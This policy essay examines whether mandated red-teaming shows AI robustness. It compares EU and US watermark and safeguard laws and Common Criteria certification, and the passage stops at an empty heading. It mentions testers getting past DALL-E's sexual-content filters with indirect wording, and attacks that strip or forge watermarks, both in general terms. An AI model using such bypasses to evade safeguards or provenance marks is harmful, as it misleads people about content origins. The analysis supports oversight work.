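# Legally Mandated Adversarial Testing as Evidence of AI Robustness

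## What adversarial testing is and when its results are informative

In adversarial testing, also known as red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, as an attacker would. Governments have used it for decades to decide which computer products they can trust with secrets, and lawmakers are now writing it into the rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The aim is to learn about a system's robustness, or how well it keeps working as intended when someone tries to defeat it. A test is informative if a weak system is much less likely to pass it than a strong one.

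A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that a detector can read to show its origin. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark what their systems produce, and the marking must be robust as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission. One recognised way to comply is to sign the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which had about 190 signatories by the Commission's July count. Signatories must assess how their marking holds up against malicious behaviour, such as removing or copying the mark. But each signatory chooses which attacks count as plausible, relies on internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised methods exist, and decides whether to bring in outside red-teamers.

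Suppose a company reports that its watermark passed an adversarial test, and a newspaper editor has a suspicious photograph in which the company's detector finds no mark. The photograph may be real, another company's system may have made it, or this company's system may have made it and somebody removed the mark. The reported pass helps the editor rule out the last possibility only if a weak watermark would have failed the same test.

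### Red teams and what they attack

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from that definition and describes how OpenAI red-teams its models and systems. Some testers write attacks by hand, and others use AI models to generate them in bulk. The two methods are often combined, with people finding a weakness and a program generating more examples of it. The testers may be company staff or outsiders.

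Much adversarial testing targets safeguards, which are measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions. Someone attacking a watermark may try to remove it or to put it on something the AI system never made. The California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), a bill that stalled in the state senate that August, would have required companies to test for both attacks.

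Red-teaming is most informative when it finds a flaw. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E discovered a category of indirect wording that got past the filters on sexual content, and the company strengthened the filters before release. Such a flaw is real regardless of who paid for the search. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the testers' effort and skill and on which version of the system they tested. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a test of an early version with only some of its safeguards in place will not represent the safety of the released product. Testing the released product avoids this problem, but the public already has access to it by then.

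Attacks can be static or adaptive, and the difference greatly affects how much passing a test shows about robustness. A static attack comes from a fixed list, which for a watermarked image might include compression, cropping, and printing followed by scanning. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or tunes against a particular defence, for instance by using a watermark detector's answers as feedback. That is a realistic worry in Europe because signatories of the code have to make a detector available, in most cases to the general public, though the code encourages them to limit how often anyone can query it. A company that knows the static list can build its product to survive those attacks, but it cannot prepare in the same way for an attack that nobody has designed yet.

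### Who does what in a certification system

Security engineers have long used tests as the basis for certification, and AI lawmakers can borrow their vocabulary and learn from their mistakes. The main international standard is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), under which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor makes the product and seeks the certificate, often because some government buyers require one. A government body, called the scheme, licenses the laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificates.

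The relying party is whoever acts on the result, usually but not always the buyer. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes banks that cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed card payments, often without disclosing the reports behind it.

An evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the vendor specifies which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate, called the target of evaluation, and what the vendor claims for it. Many classes of product also have a protection profile, a standard set of security requirements that every vendor in the class can be held to. The laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's manuals, runs the tests, looks for vulnerabilities and sends a technical report to the scheme. The security target and a certification report are made public, but the laboratory's technical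 report is not.

The resulting certificate covers less than most buyers probably imagine. According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of evaluation failures by a former laboratory evaluator, it covers one version of the product, in one configuration, examined against the requirements in the product's own security target. It does not cover the next software update or any features the vendor left outside the boundary, even if they are the ones customers use most.

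Common Criteria certificates have traditionally carried an assurance level (EAL) that grades how deeply the laboratory examined the product, from basic functional testing at level 1 to formal mathematical verification of the design at level 7. The US scheme has since dropped these grades and holds every product in a category to the same protection profile. FIPS 140, the US government standard for products that perform cryptography, has four levels. Level 1 requires correct cryptography with little physical protection, level 2 adds signs that reveal tampering, level 3 adds active defences against it, and level 4 is for devices that should withstand every known physical way of extracting their keys. Neither scale measures how much of the product lies inside the boundary, so a product can earn a high level even if the laboratory examined only a small part of it.

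### From the Ware Report to commercial laboratories

In the 1960s, American defence agencies kept computers that held secrets in locked vaults. That stopped working once many people, some of them without security clearance, needed to share one machine from distant terminals. The Defense Department asked a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation what to do. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating how effective a system's security controls are. He wanted the testers to be experts acting for the authority responsible for the system, and the team that certified the design to be separate from both the users and the designers. Where the information was sensitive enough, he wanted some attempts to break in to be unannounced. He also wanted the system certified again when it was installed, at intervals after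 that, and after malfunctions or modifications.

Government staff did the testing at first. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts how the Defense Department set up a computer security centre inside the National Security Agency in 1981 and published evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The criteria sorted products into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1 for a verified design. Evaluators from the government and federally funded research centres assigned the classes, and vendors were sometimes unhappy with the results. An early draft of the criteria had named RACF, an IBM product for controlling access to files, as a candidate for class C2, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in the lower class C1, reportedly because it could not guarantee that a new file would contain no data left over from deleted ones.

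That grade is some evidence that the government's testers could say no to a powerful company. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because RACF fell short on a required feature, which testers could discover without breaking into anything.

The process was also slow. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, put the usual wait at two to three years, and vendors needed a government sponsor to join the queue, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. European governments instead kept only the highest levels of evaluation in government laboratories and left the rest to commercial ones, which the vendor paid and the government regulated. The Common Criteria replaced both the American and the European criteria in 1999 and adopted the commercial model, in the hope of getting more products evaluated at lower cost. The vendor now both selects and pays the laboratory.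 Murdoch and colleagues call this a clear conflict of interest, but add that the designers saw the problem and so left the final decision to the certification scheme.

Compromised private testers were probably not the only problem. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication, writes that when independent researchers began looking for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. Government teams still did most American evaluations at that time. This is a participant's judgement rather than a count, but if it is right, changing who does the testing will not fix everything, and what they test against also matters.

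### Conformity and robustness

A product that meets a standard's listed requirements conforms to it, but the product is robust only if attackers fail to defeat it. People very easily mistake conformity for robustness, and locks show why they shouldn't. Anderson and Fuloria describe American standards that required high-security locks to resist picking for a given time. The standards did not cover "bumping", a covert technique that turned out to work on most of the high-security locks on the market, so a lock could conform fully and still open for anyone who knew the technique. In Anderson and Fuloria's view, the vendors had in effect written the standards themselves and tested against threats they could handle fairly easily.

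A product may also be secure and still not pass. Patel describes evaluations that stop because the certificate for an encryption algorithm covers a different processor from the one in the product, or predates the latest patch.

Conformity still has value. If the list contains the attacks that real attackers use, a product that meets it will also tend to be robust, although attackers can still try attacks that aren't on the list. A fixed list also allows two laboratories to apply it in the same way.

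### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

The standard to apply is that a pass counts as evidence only so far as a weak product would have failed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this:

P(strong | pass) = P(pass | strong) × P(strong) ÷ [P(pass | strong) × P(strong) + P(pass | weak) × P(weak)]

The left-hand side is the probability that a product is strong, given that it passed. Among 100 strong and 100 weak products, a reader should be 50% confident before any test that a given product is strong. Strong products pass 95% of the time. If weak products pass 85% of the time, then 95 strong and 85 weak products pass, and a pass raises the reader's confidence only to 95/180, or 53%. If weak products pass only 20% of the time, then 95 strong and 20 weak products pass, and confidence rises to 95/115, or 83%.

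| Weak products that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

Even the lenient test in the middle row is informative when a product fails it, because confidence falls from 50% to 25% (right-hand column). This is one reason to publish failures along with passes.

Repeating a lenient test adds only a little evidence each time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the product is strong by the ratio of strong products' pass rate to weak products' pass rate, which is about 1.12 for the lenient test and 4.75 for the strict one. It would take passes on about fourteen independent lenient tests to match a single pass on the strict one. If the lenient tests all use the same list of attacks, the later ones add hardly any evidence.

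The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed before the test. A reader who thought only one product in five was strong should put the chance that a product is strong at 54% after it passes a strict test, and at 22% after it passes a lenient one.

A pass can even be a sign that a company is less trustworthy. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, which found that websites with a voluntary seal of trustworthiness were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites picked at random. For a dishonest operator, buying the seal was cheaper than cleaning up. A legal mandate should weaken this effect, because both honest and dishonest companies have to take the test, but it doesn't make the test harder to pass.

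The calculation simplifies by treating products as either strong or weak. In practice, a product that withstands an amateur may quickly fail against an intelligence agency. "Weak" therefore has to mean weak against a particular kind of attacker, and a test result means little unless we know which kind.

The pass rates above are invented for illustration. A real certificate does not state how often weak products pass the test, which is the most important number for judging the result. Critics of certification suspect that three things in particular might raise this rate. The first is laboratory capture, the pressure on a tester to please the company that chooses and pays it. The second is narrow scoping, which means setting the test's boundary or attack list so that the likely failures lie outside it. The third is attack drift, in which a test result becomes outdated as new attacks appear.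 Attack drift is why Murdoch and colleagues wanted payment terminals recertified whenever criminals learned something new.

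## What the laws on AI watermarks and safeguards require

How many weak products pass a mandated test depends a good deal on how the law describes the test. A law can name the testers or let the company choose them. It can also specify the attacks, the pass mark, who reads the results and the penalty for a bad result. The AI laws and codes now in force leave most of these details open. They generally require a company to make something robust, or to assess a risk and publish its plans for managing it, and few require anyone to attack the product.

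### AB 3211, the California bill with a red team

The most detailed rules for testing watermarks come from a bill that never became law. Assembly Member Wicks introduced California's AB 3211 in February 2024, and it went through several versions. The June version would have required generative AI companies to run red-teaming exercises with third-party experts before releasing any new system, and every year after that. The exercises would have had to establish whether people could easily remove the watermark or use the company's system to add one to genuine content. If customers could download and modify the system, the company would also have had to test whether they could turn off the watermarking.

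The company would have had to post a summary on its website, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and send the full report to the state's Department of Technology within six months. A separate clause gave it 96 hours to report any material weakness it discovered in its marking and required it to warn other companies that might have the same problem. The maximum penalty for a violation was $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater.

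Even so, the bill did not set a passing standard for red-teaming. It did not define "easily", and a company did not break any rule merely by getting a bad result. A bad result might have helped show that the company had broken a separate rule requiring watermarks to be as hard to remove as the state of the art allowed. An earlier version of the bill let companies keep older systems without watermarks on the market if, among other options, they could build a detector that recognised the system's output with 99% accuracy, as measured by an independent auditor. That threshold concerned accuracy rather than resistance to attack, and the June amendments deleted it.

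The company would also have chosen its own outside experts, and the agency receiving the reports, the Department of Technology, had little background in this kind of work. In *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the department mostly manages the state government's own computing, and suggested that Wicks consider whether it was the right enforcer. The committee also calculated that Meta, which had revenue of $134 billion in 2023, could have been fined $6.7 billion for a single violation.

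Later amendments weakened most of this. The copy of *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, does not require third-party experts or annual retesting. The company had to test any new marking method before its general release and report to the state within 90 days. If it used a supplier's tool, it could rely on the supplier's tests. Academic institutions could ask for a summary, but the company could refuse if disclosure would weaken its watermark. The top penalty fell to $100,000 per violation, or $25,000 if the violation was neither intentional nor grossly negligent.

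One amendment might have made the test stricter by requiring companies to follow relevant guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. If those guidelines had specified any attacks, companies would have had less choice over which ones to use. The bill went to the Senate's inactive file on 31 August 2024 at the request of Senator Gonzalez, and it is now defunct.

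### The California law that passed

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires watermarks but does not require companies to test them. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio these systems create, and the disclosure must name the company, the system and the time of creation. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, so it is now in force.

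The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The Act does not require the company to try removing the mark, to have anyone else try, or to report to the state on how hard it is to remove. It also does not require resistance to false marks. The company must offer a free detector and collect users' feedback on it, which is about as close as the Act comes to outside scrutiny.

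Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. They would presumably have to show that the mark was easier to remove than it needed to be, so in effect they would do the adversarial testing, after the product was already in use.

AB 853 also extends the Act to other businesses. From 2027, large online platforms must check content for marks that follow established standards and show users the results, and sites that host AI systems for download must not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosure. Requirements for camera and phone makers begin in 2028. None of these additions requires a robustness test.

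### Europe's marking rule and its code

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act is binding and covers text as well as images, audio and video. It requires robustness "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defined robustness as the ability to tell a system's output from other content after both common alterations and adversarial attacks, so a company cannot argue that deliberate removal is outside the rule.

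The guidelines treat feasibility as objective, so a company cannot use its own lack of money or skill as an excuse. But it does not have to use techniques that are not yet on the market, and the "state of the art" means accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research. This leaves defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers can use new research as soon as it appears. Companies must still keep adapting their marking as accepted practice changes.

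The European Commission's voluntary code of practice gives more detail and sets different requirements for ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. Signatories must ensure that their marking is robust to a list of ordinary operations, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing and filming a screen with a camera. For malicious behaviour, signatories choose the threats themselves and must ensure only that robustness "is assessed", although a more general clause calls for performance to be maintained under attack as far as feasible.

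Signatories measure the results with the same metrics they use for unaltered content, such as the detector's error rate. The code sets no maximum error rate, so a signatory could carry out a thorough assessment, record that removal usually succeeds, and argue that nothing better was feasible.

The code also distinguishes duties, marked by the word "will", from options, marked by "encouraged" or "may". Signatories must test before release and "regularly thereafter", but updating the threat assessment as attacks change is optional. A signatory could arguably comply by rerunning the same attacks every year, though the code does tie testing to the evolving state of the art. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, found that the final version toned down some of the first draft's obligations and separated mandatory measures from voluntary ones more clearly.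 The final version made one duty firmer by requiring signatories to make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027.

The public does not see the test results. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators who check products on sale, can make a reasoned request for a signatory's compliance documents and for access to its marking and detection tools. The tools may be more useful than the documents, because an authority could use them to run its own attacks.

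The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives similar powers to the Commission's AI Office. The Office supervises most systems whose maker, or another firm in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems inside very large online platforms. It can order access to a system, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including any penalties. European authorities can therefore arrange independent attacks on watermarks, but they are not required to.

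A company that finds a shortcoming must correct it. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, so a company that signs and follows the code can still breach the Act and be fined.

Signing the code still has benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, and authorities may reduce a company's fine for adhering to it. In *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the European Commission warns that companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information and may have to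 compare their own measures with the code's. A company must sign the marking section as a whole, including the testing commitments, but it can withdraw its signature later.

The marking duty now applies to both old and new systems, because the Omnibus's four-month extension for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026.

### European rules on safeguards

The Omnibus also created a rule about safeguards, which took effect on the same day. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maker of an ordinary image generator also breaches the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

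Under the regulation's preamble, "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art. They must also "demonstrably" prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways "without significant technical modification". This roughly describes the attacker the safeguards must withstand, which would include somebody who rewords a request but probably not somebody who retrains a downloaded model. None of the watermark texts describes an attacker even this precisely.

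The regulation does not require a test, but a company would struggle to show much without one. Red-teaming for this purpose raises a legal problem because the testers may produce illegal images. The preamble addresses this by listing red-teaming among the activities that national law can exempt from the ban on child abuse material. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

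Article 55 of the AI Act is the only binding text covered here that explicitly requires adversarial testing. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article sets no score that a model must reach, and developers may do the testing themselves.

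The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching it since 2 August 2026. According to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for breaching the watermark rules.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the chapter, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) and attempts to retrain the model. The chapter also goes further than the Act by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, examine the model, with two exceptions.

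A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable because few people can do this work, but it means that a shortage of testers lowers the standard of testing.

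The developer appoints the evaluators and writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories report the results to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The chapter brings outside evaluators into the testing, which the watermark code leaves optional, but both codes let the company decide what counts as a pass.

### American rules on safeguards

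California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

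The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess these risks and to check that its safeguards work. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators would comply if it disclosed this, as long as its own framework did not promise to use them.

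The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include false statements, failure to report a serious incident and failure to follow the published framework. Because a company can be penalized for not following its own framework, it has some reason to promise little in it. But customers and journalists can read the framework and compare it with competitors' frameworks, which they cannot do with the European test reports.

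New York's RAISE Act is also binding, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. At least on paper, the result of a risk assessment would have decided whether a company could release a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives 15 days. The Act also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

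At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before they know the standards. Auditing internal controls is also different from attacking a product, so an auditor might confirm that a company follows its testing procedure without learning whether the safeguards withstand attacks.

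### Why the drafters left so much open

The most common reason for flexible wording is that nobody has agreed on how to measure robustness. The preamble to the watermark code acknowledges that for most content no single marking technique satisfies the law, and that watermarking still needs standards. Garina observes that the code came before common evaluation methods. Late standards are also part of the reason the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those on robustness, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

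Drafters also worried that the technology would advance faster than the law. The watermark code lets signatories switch to a new technique if they can prove that it performs at least as well. In California, committee staff reported after talking to Wicks that the lack of a single standard in AB 3211 was partly deliberate. Wicks hoped that requiring a good-faith effort would push the industry to develop best practices.

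The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) reports that a coalition of industry groups, including TechNet and NetChoice, drew the opposite conclusion and called the bill's requirements "technologically premature". The coalition argued that the part of the bill covering text was impossible to obey because no program could watermark text. According to the same document, Google had announced a text watermark the month before, so this objection was quickly becoming outdated, though such a watermark may still be easy to remove. Wicks replied that no system is perfect, and that watermarks combined with red-teaming would still make deception harder and riskier.

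Cost was a third concern. An early draft required a detector that could check thousands of items a minute. The Assembly committee feared this would be so expensive that only large, established companies could release AI systems, and it proposed a simpler tool for checking single items. The European code provides for easier compliance for small and medium-sized firms and lets companies that build on another developer's model reuse that developer's tests. The Omnibus extended a lower cap on fines to somewhat larger firms, which now pay at most the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower.

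These are good reasons for keeping a numerical pass mark out of a statute for now, but weaker ones for letting the company choose the attacks or keep the results from the public. Someone else could choose the attacks, and the results could be published, without an agreed benchmark. Publishing full results could help attackers, but AB 3211 addressed that risk by calling for summaries that left out the dangerous details. Cost to small firms cannot explain why SB 53's main duties include no compulsory outside test, since those duties apply only to very large companies.

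### The texts compared

"Company" in the table means the developer of the AI system.

| Text and status | Who tests | Who chooses the attacks | What counts as passing | Who sees the result | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3211, June 2024 text (never law) | Company with outside experts | Company, but must cover removal and false marks | No threshold | State gets full report, public gets summary | Report of material weaknesses within 96 hours; up to $1 million or 5% of revenue for violations |
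| AB 3211, later text (never law) | Company | Company, following NIST guidelines | No threshold | State; academics on request | Up to $100,000 for violations |
| California SB 942 (binding) | No test | Nobody | Mark "extraordinarily difficult to remove", if feasible | No result to see | $5,000 per violation per day |
| EU Article 50(2) (binding) with watermark code (voluntary) | Company; outside experts optional | Company | No threshold; state of the art | Regulators on request | Correction; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
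| EU ban on intimate and child abuse imagery (binding) | No compulsory test | Nobody, but foreseeable circumvention counts | Safeguards "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce the output | Regulators on request | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU Article 55 (binding) | Company | Company, using state-of-the-art protocols | No threshold | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
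| EU Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Company and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Company and evaluators | Company's own risk criteria | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | More safeguards before going ahead |
| California SB 53 (binding) | Company; outside evaluators optional | Company | Company's own thresholds | Public gets summary | Up to $1 million for breaking the company's own framework or the reporting rules |
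| New York RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Company; outside evaluators optional | Company | Company's own thresholds | Public, much as under SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside auditors, due by 31 December 2026 | Not settled by the announced deadlines | Control standards due by 31 January 2027 | Not settled by the announced deadlines | No legal penalty |

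## How certification laboratories test: evidence from evaluators

Common Criteria evaluations have set rules for much of what the AI laws leave open. Governments license the testers, and official documents prescribe many of the tests step by step and define what counts as passing. But the vendor still strongly influences what the tests cover, and laboratories examine some parts of a product far more thoroughly than others.

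Patel, who evaluated network and server products at an accredited American laboratory, gives the most detailed insider account. Patel sorts the failures into nine kinds.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Vendor draws the boundary too wide or too narrow | Delay, or a certificate that omits what customers use |
| Matching the protection profile | Product lacks a required feature | Delay while the vendor changes the product |
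| Checking claims | Product does not do what its security target claims | Testing stops until the vendor amends the claim |
| Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | Repeated work |
| Cryptography | Vendor cannot document parts that other companies made | Delay while suppliers respond |
| Test coverage | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | A pass that looks stronger than it is |
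| Vulnerability analysis | Search for flaws is shallower than buyers imagine | A pass that looks stronger than it is |
| Manuals | Instructions do not lead to the certified configuration | Delay, and later customers running something else |
| After certification | Product and settings change | An outdated certificate |

Several of these problems mostly waste time and money. Others make a pass weaker evidence, because they let a weak product through or leave customers using something the laboratory never tested.

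Patel's experience comes from one laboratory under one national scheme between 2019 and 2021. Because of client confidentiality, the paper leaves out that laboratory's cases and takes its named examples from public documents. It can explain how a weak product passes, but it does not estimate how often any failure occurs.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025), a US government audit, describes one evaluation in unusual detail, including what happened after certification. The products were Ivanti Connect Secure, a virtual private network (VPN) that gives remote staff an encrypted connection to their employer's network, and Ivanti Policy Secure, which controls who can join a network.

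The National Security Agency runs the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). A vendor first picks one of nine licensed laboratories. According to NIAP officials, the vendor and laboratory then work closely together to select the features to test, choose a protection profile and draft the security target.

The evaluator then sets up the product, which Patel describes as the first real test of the vendor's manual. Steps may be missing or menu names out of date, and sometimes the evaluator has to reset the device and start again. After setup, most tests try things the product should refuse, such as wrong passwords, oversized packets and broken security certificates. The evaluator keeps screenshots and recordings of network traffic for each test so that a reviewer can check what happened.

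The laboratory also looks for known vulnerabilities. It searched for them in the Ivanti products on 5 and 6 October 2023 and finished its reports on 15 December. In January 2024 Ivanti began disclosing serious new vulnerabilities, some of which attackers were exploiting. On 6 February the laboratory searched again and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. On 8 February Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability, and it later replaced its patches because the attacks were continuing.

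NIAP officials check a laboratory's reports for accuracy and completeness. They approved these reports and certified both products on 23 February. They told the auditors that they had not known about the fifth vulnerability or the replacement patches, and NIAP's procedure did not require them to check for either.

The auditors came across this evaluation while investigating a security crisis, so it is probably worse than average. NIAP has since required the final search to take place within 30 days before it lists the product, according to *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, an article by the accredited laboratory atsec. The same update reduced the number of flaws that automatically block a listing to those that are remotely exploitable, cause one of a few serious kinds of harm, and affect a component that the evaluated part of the product uses. NIAP can still demand other fixes,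 but the vendor's choice of which parts to have evaluated now affects which known flaws automatically block a listing.

### How the scope narrows

The simplest way to narrow an evaluation's scope is to leave a feature out. If a device served as both a VPN and ordinary network equipment, NIAP let the vendor and laboratory test only one of those uses. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that NIAP had not required tests of the Ivanti products' core features. The current rulebook for testing network equipment, ND iTC's *Supporting Document* (2025), tells evaluators not to run its tests for requirements that the security target does not claim.

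A vendor can also assign a security function to the "operational environment", meaning everything around the product that the laboratory assumes works and doesn't test. For example, a product might rely on the customer's staff directory to check passwords. Patel accepts that each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

A product can also pass despite known weaknesses if evaluators assume its environment will protect it. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) lets an evaluator set aside a potential vulnerability if something in the operational environment would prevent anyone from exploiting it. For example, a product that someone could tamper with by hand may pass on the assumption that customers will keep it in a locked room.

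Certifiers do sometimes challenge vendors. Patel found a published security target whose revision history shows the vendor widening the boundary after the certifiers objected.

Even a feature inside the boundary may have passed only in a configuration that few customers use. Anderson and Fuloria point out that the evaluation of Windows NT covered workstations without disks, which were of little use except as terminals for other computers. Ross Anderson's 2008 textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes evaluations of Windows and Linux that typically assumed no network connection and no removable media. These evaluations established little more than that the login and file permissions worked.

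Customers may not know that a certified configuration exists. Patel explains that vendors often describe it in a separate supplement, while administrators set up the product from the ordinary manual. Those who find the supplement may later change a setting to fix a problem and forget to change it back. Whenever the vendor issues a security patch, customers have to choose between keeping the certified version and installing the safer, patched one.

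Assumptions about the attacker can also narrow an evaluation's scope. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 against a profile meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from casual or accidental breaches. The profile explicitly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* concluded that users shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, use email, or install software from anyone they don't completely trust. The certificate therefore gave buyers fairly good evidence that Windows met requirements too weak for how most of them would use it.

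Shapiro was developing a rival operating system and overstated part of the case. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software, but that level does include tests and an inspection of some source code. He also conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better. A commenter on *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, defended Microsoft, arguing that many government customers required this profile. The commenter also thought it very likely that users weren't running the evaluated configuration.

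The lock standards that covered picking but not bumping included the whole lock within the test boundary but limited the attacks tested. The picking test also became less useful with age. Anderson's chapter describes laboratories that require a lock to resist picking for ten minutes, though one certified ten years earlier might now resist for only two or three because the tools have improved. Laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks got better. American laboratories have been reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

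### Why coverage is uneven

Patel's laboratory work suggests that test coverage under the US protection profiles is most thorough for the requirements that are easiest to test, even though the profiles prescribe tests for every requirement a vendor claims.

When a product acts as the server in an encrypted connection, for example, the evaluator's own computer starts the connection and can vary one setting at a time. When the product acts as the client, it starts the connection itself and may give the evaluator little control over how. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device and run them there. A client that trusts a false server can be as dangerous as a badly protected server, but the certificate does not show that one role got less testing.

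Some failures are hard to cause on purpose. A vendor may claim that a device shuts down if its source of random numbers fails, but evaluators often cannot make the source fail from outside the device. The vendor then supplies a special version for the test, so the evaluator examines something slightly different from the product on sale.

Correct refusals are also hard to document. A recording of network traffic clearly shows a successful connection, but when a device rejects a password on an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed and might not show why. The ND iTC rulebook partly addresses this by requiring products to log a specific reason for rejecting a security certificate, such as that it had expired.

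Evaluators test requirements one at a time, offering each encryption method alone and switching on each policy alone. This makes it easy to tell which setting caused a problem, but interactions between requirements mostly go untested because nobody has to check them. For instance, a device might correctly reject a revoked security certificate on a new connection but accept it when resuming an old one. A product with 30 on/off settings has 435 pairs of settings and more than a billion possible combinations, so no laboratory could test them all.

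Patel attributes this mostly to product design and certification profiles, rarely to dishonest vendors, and not to lazy evaluators. Designers decided what outsiders could control years before anyone thought about certification, and a profile for a whole category of products has to favour tests that every product can undergo. Attackers have no such reason to limit themselves to the parts that are easy to test.

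### What vulnerability analysis means

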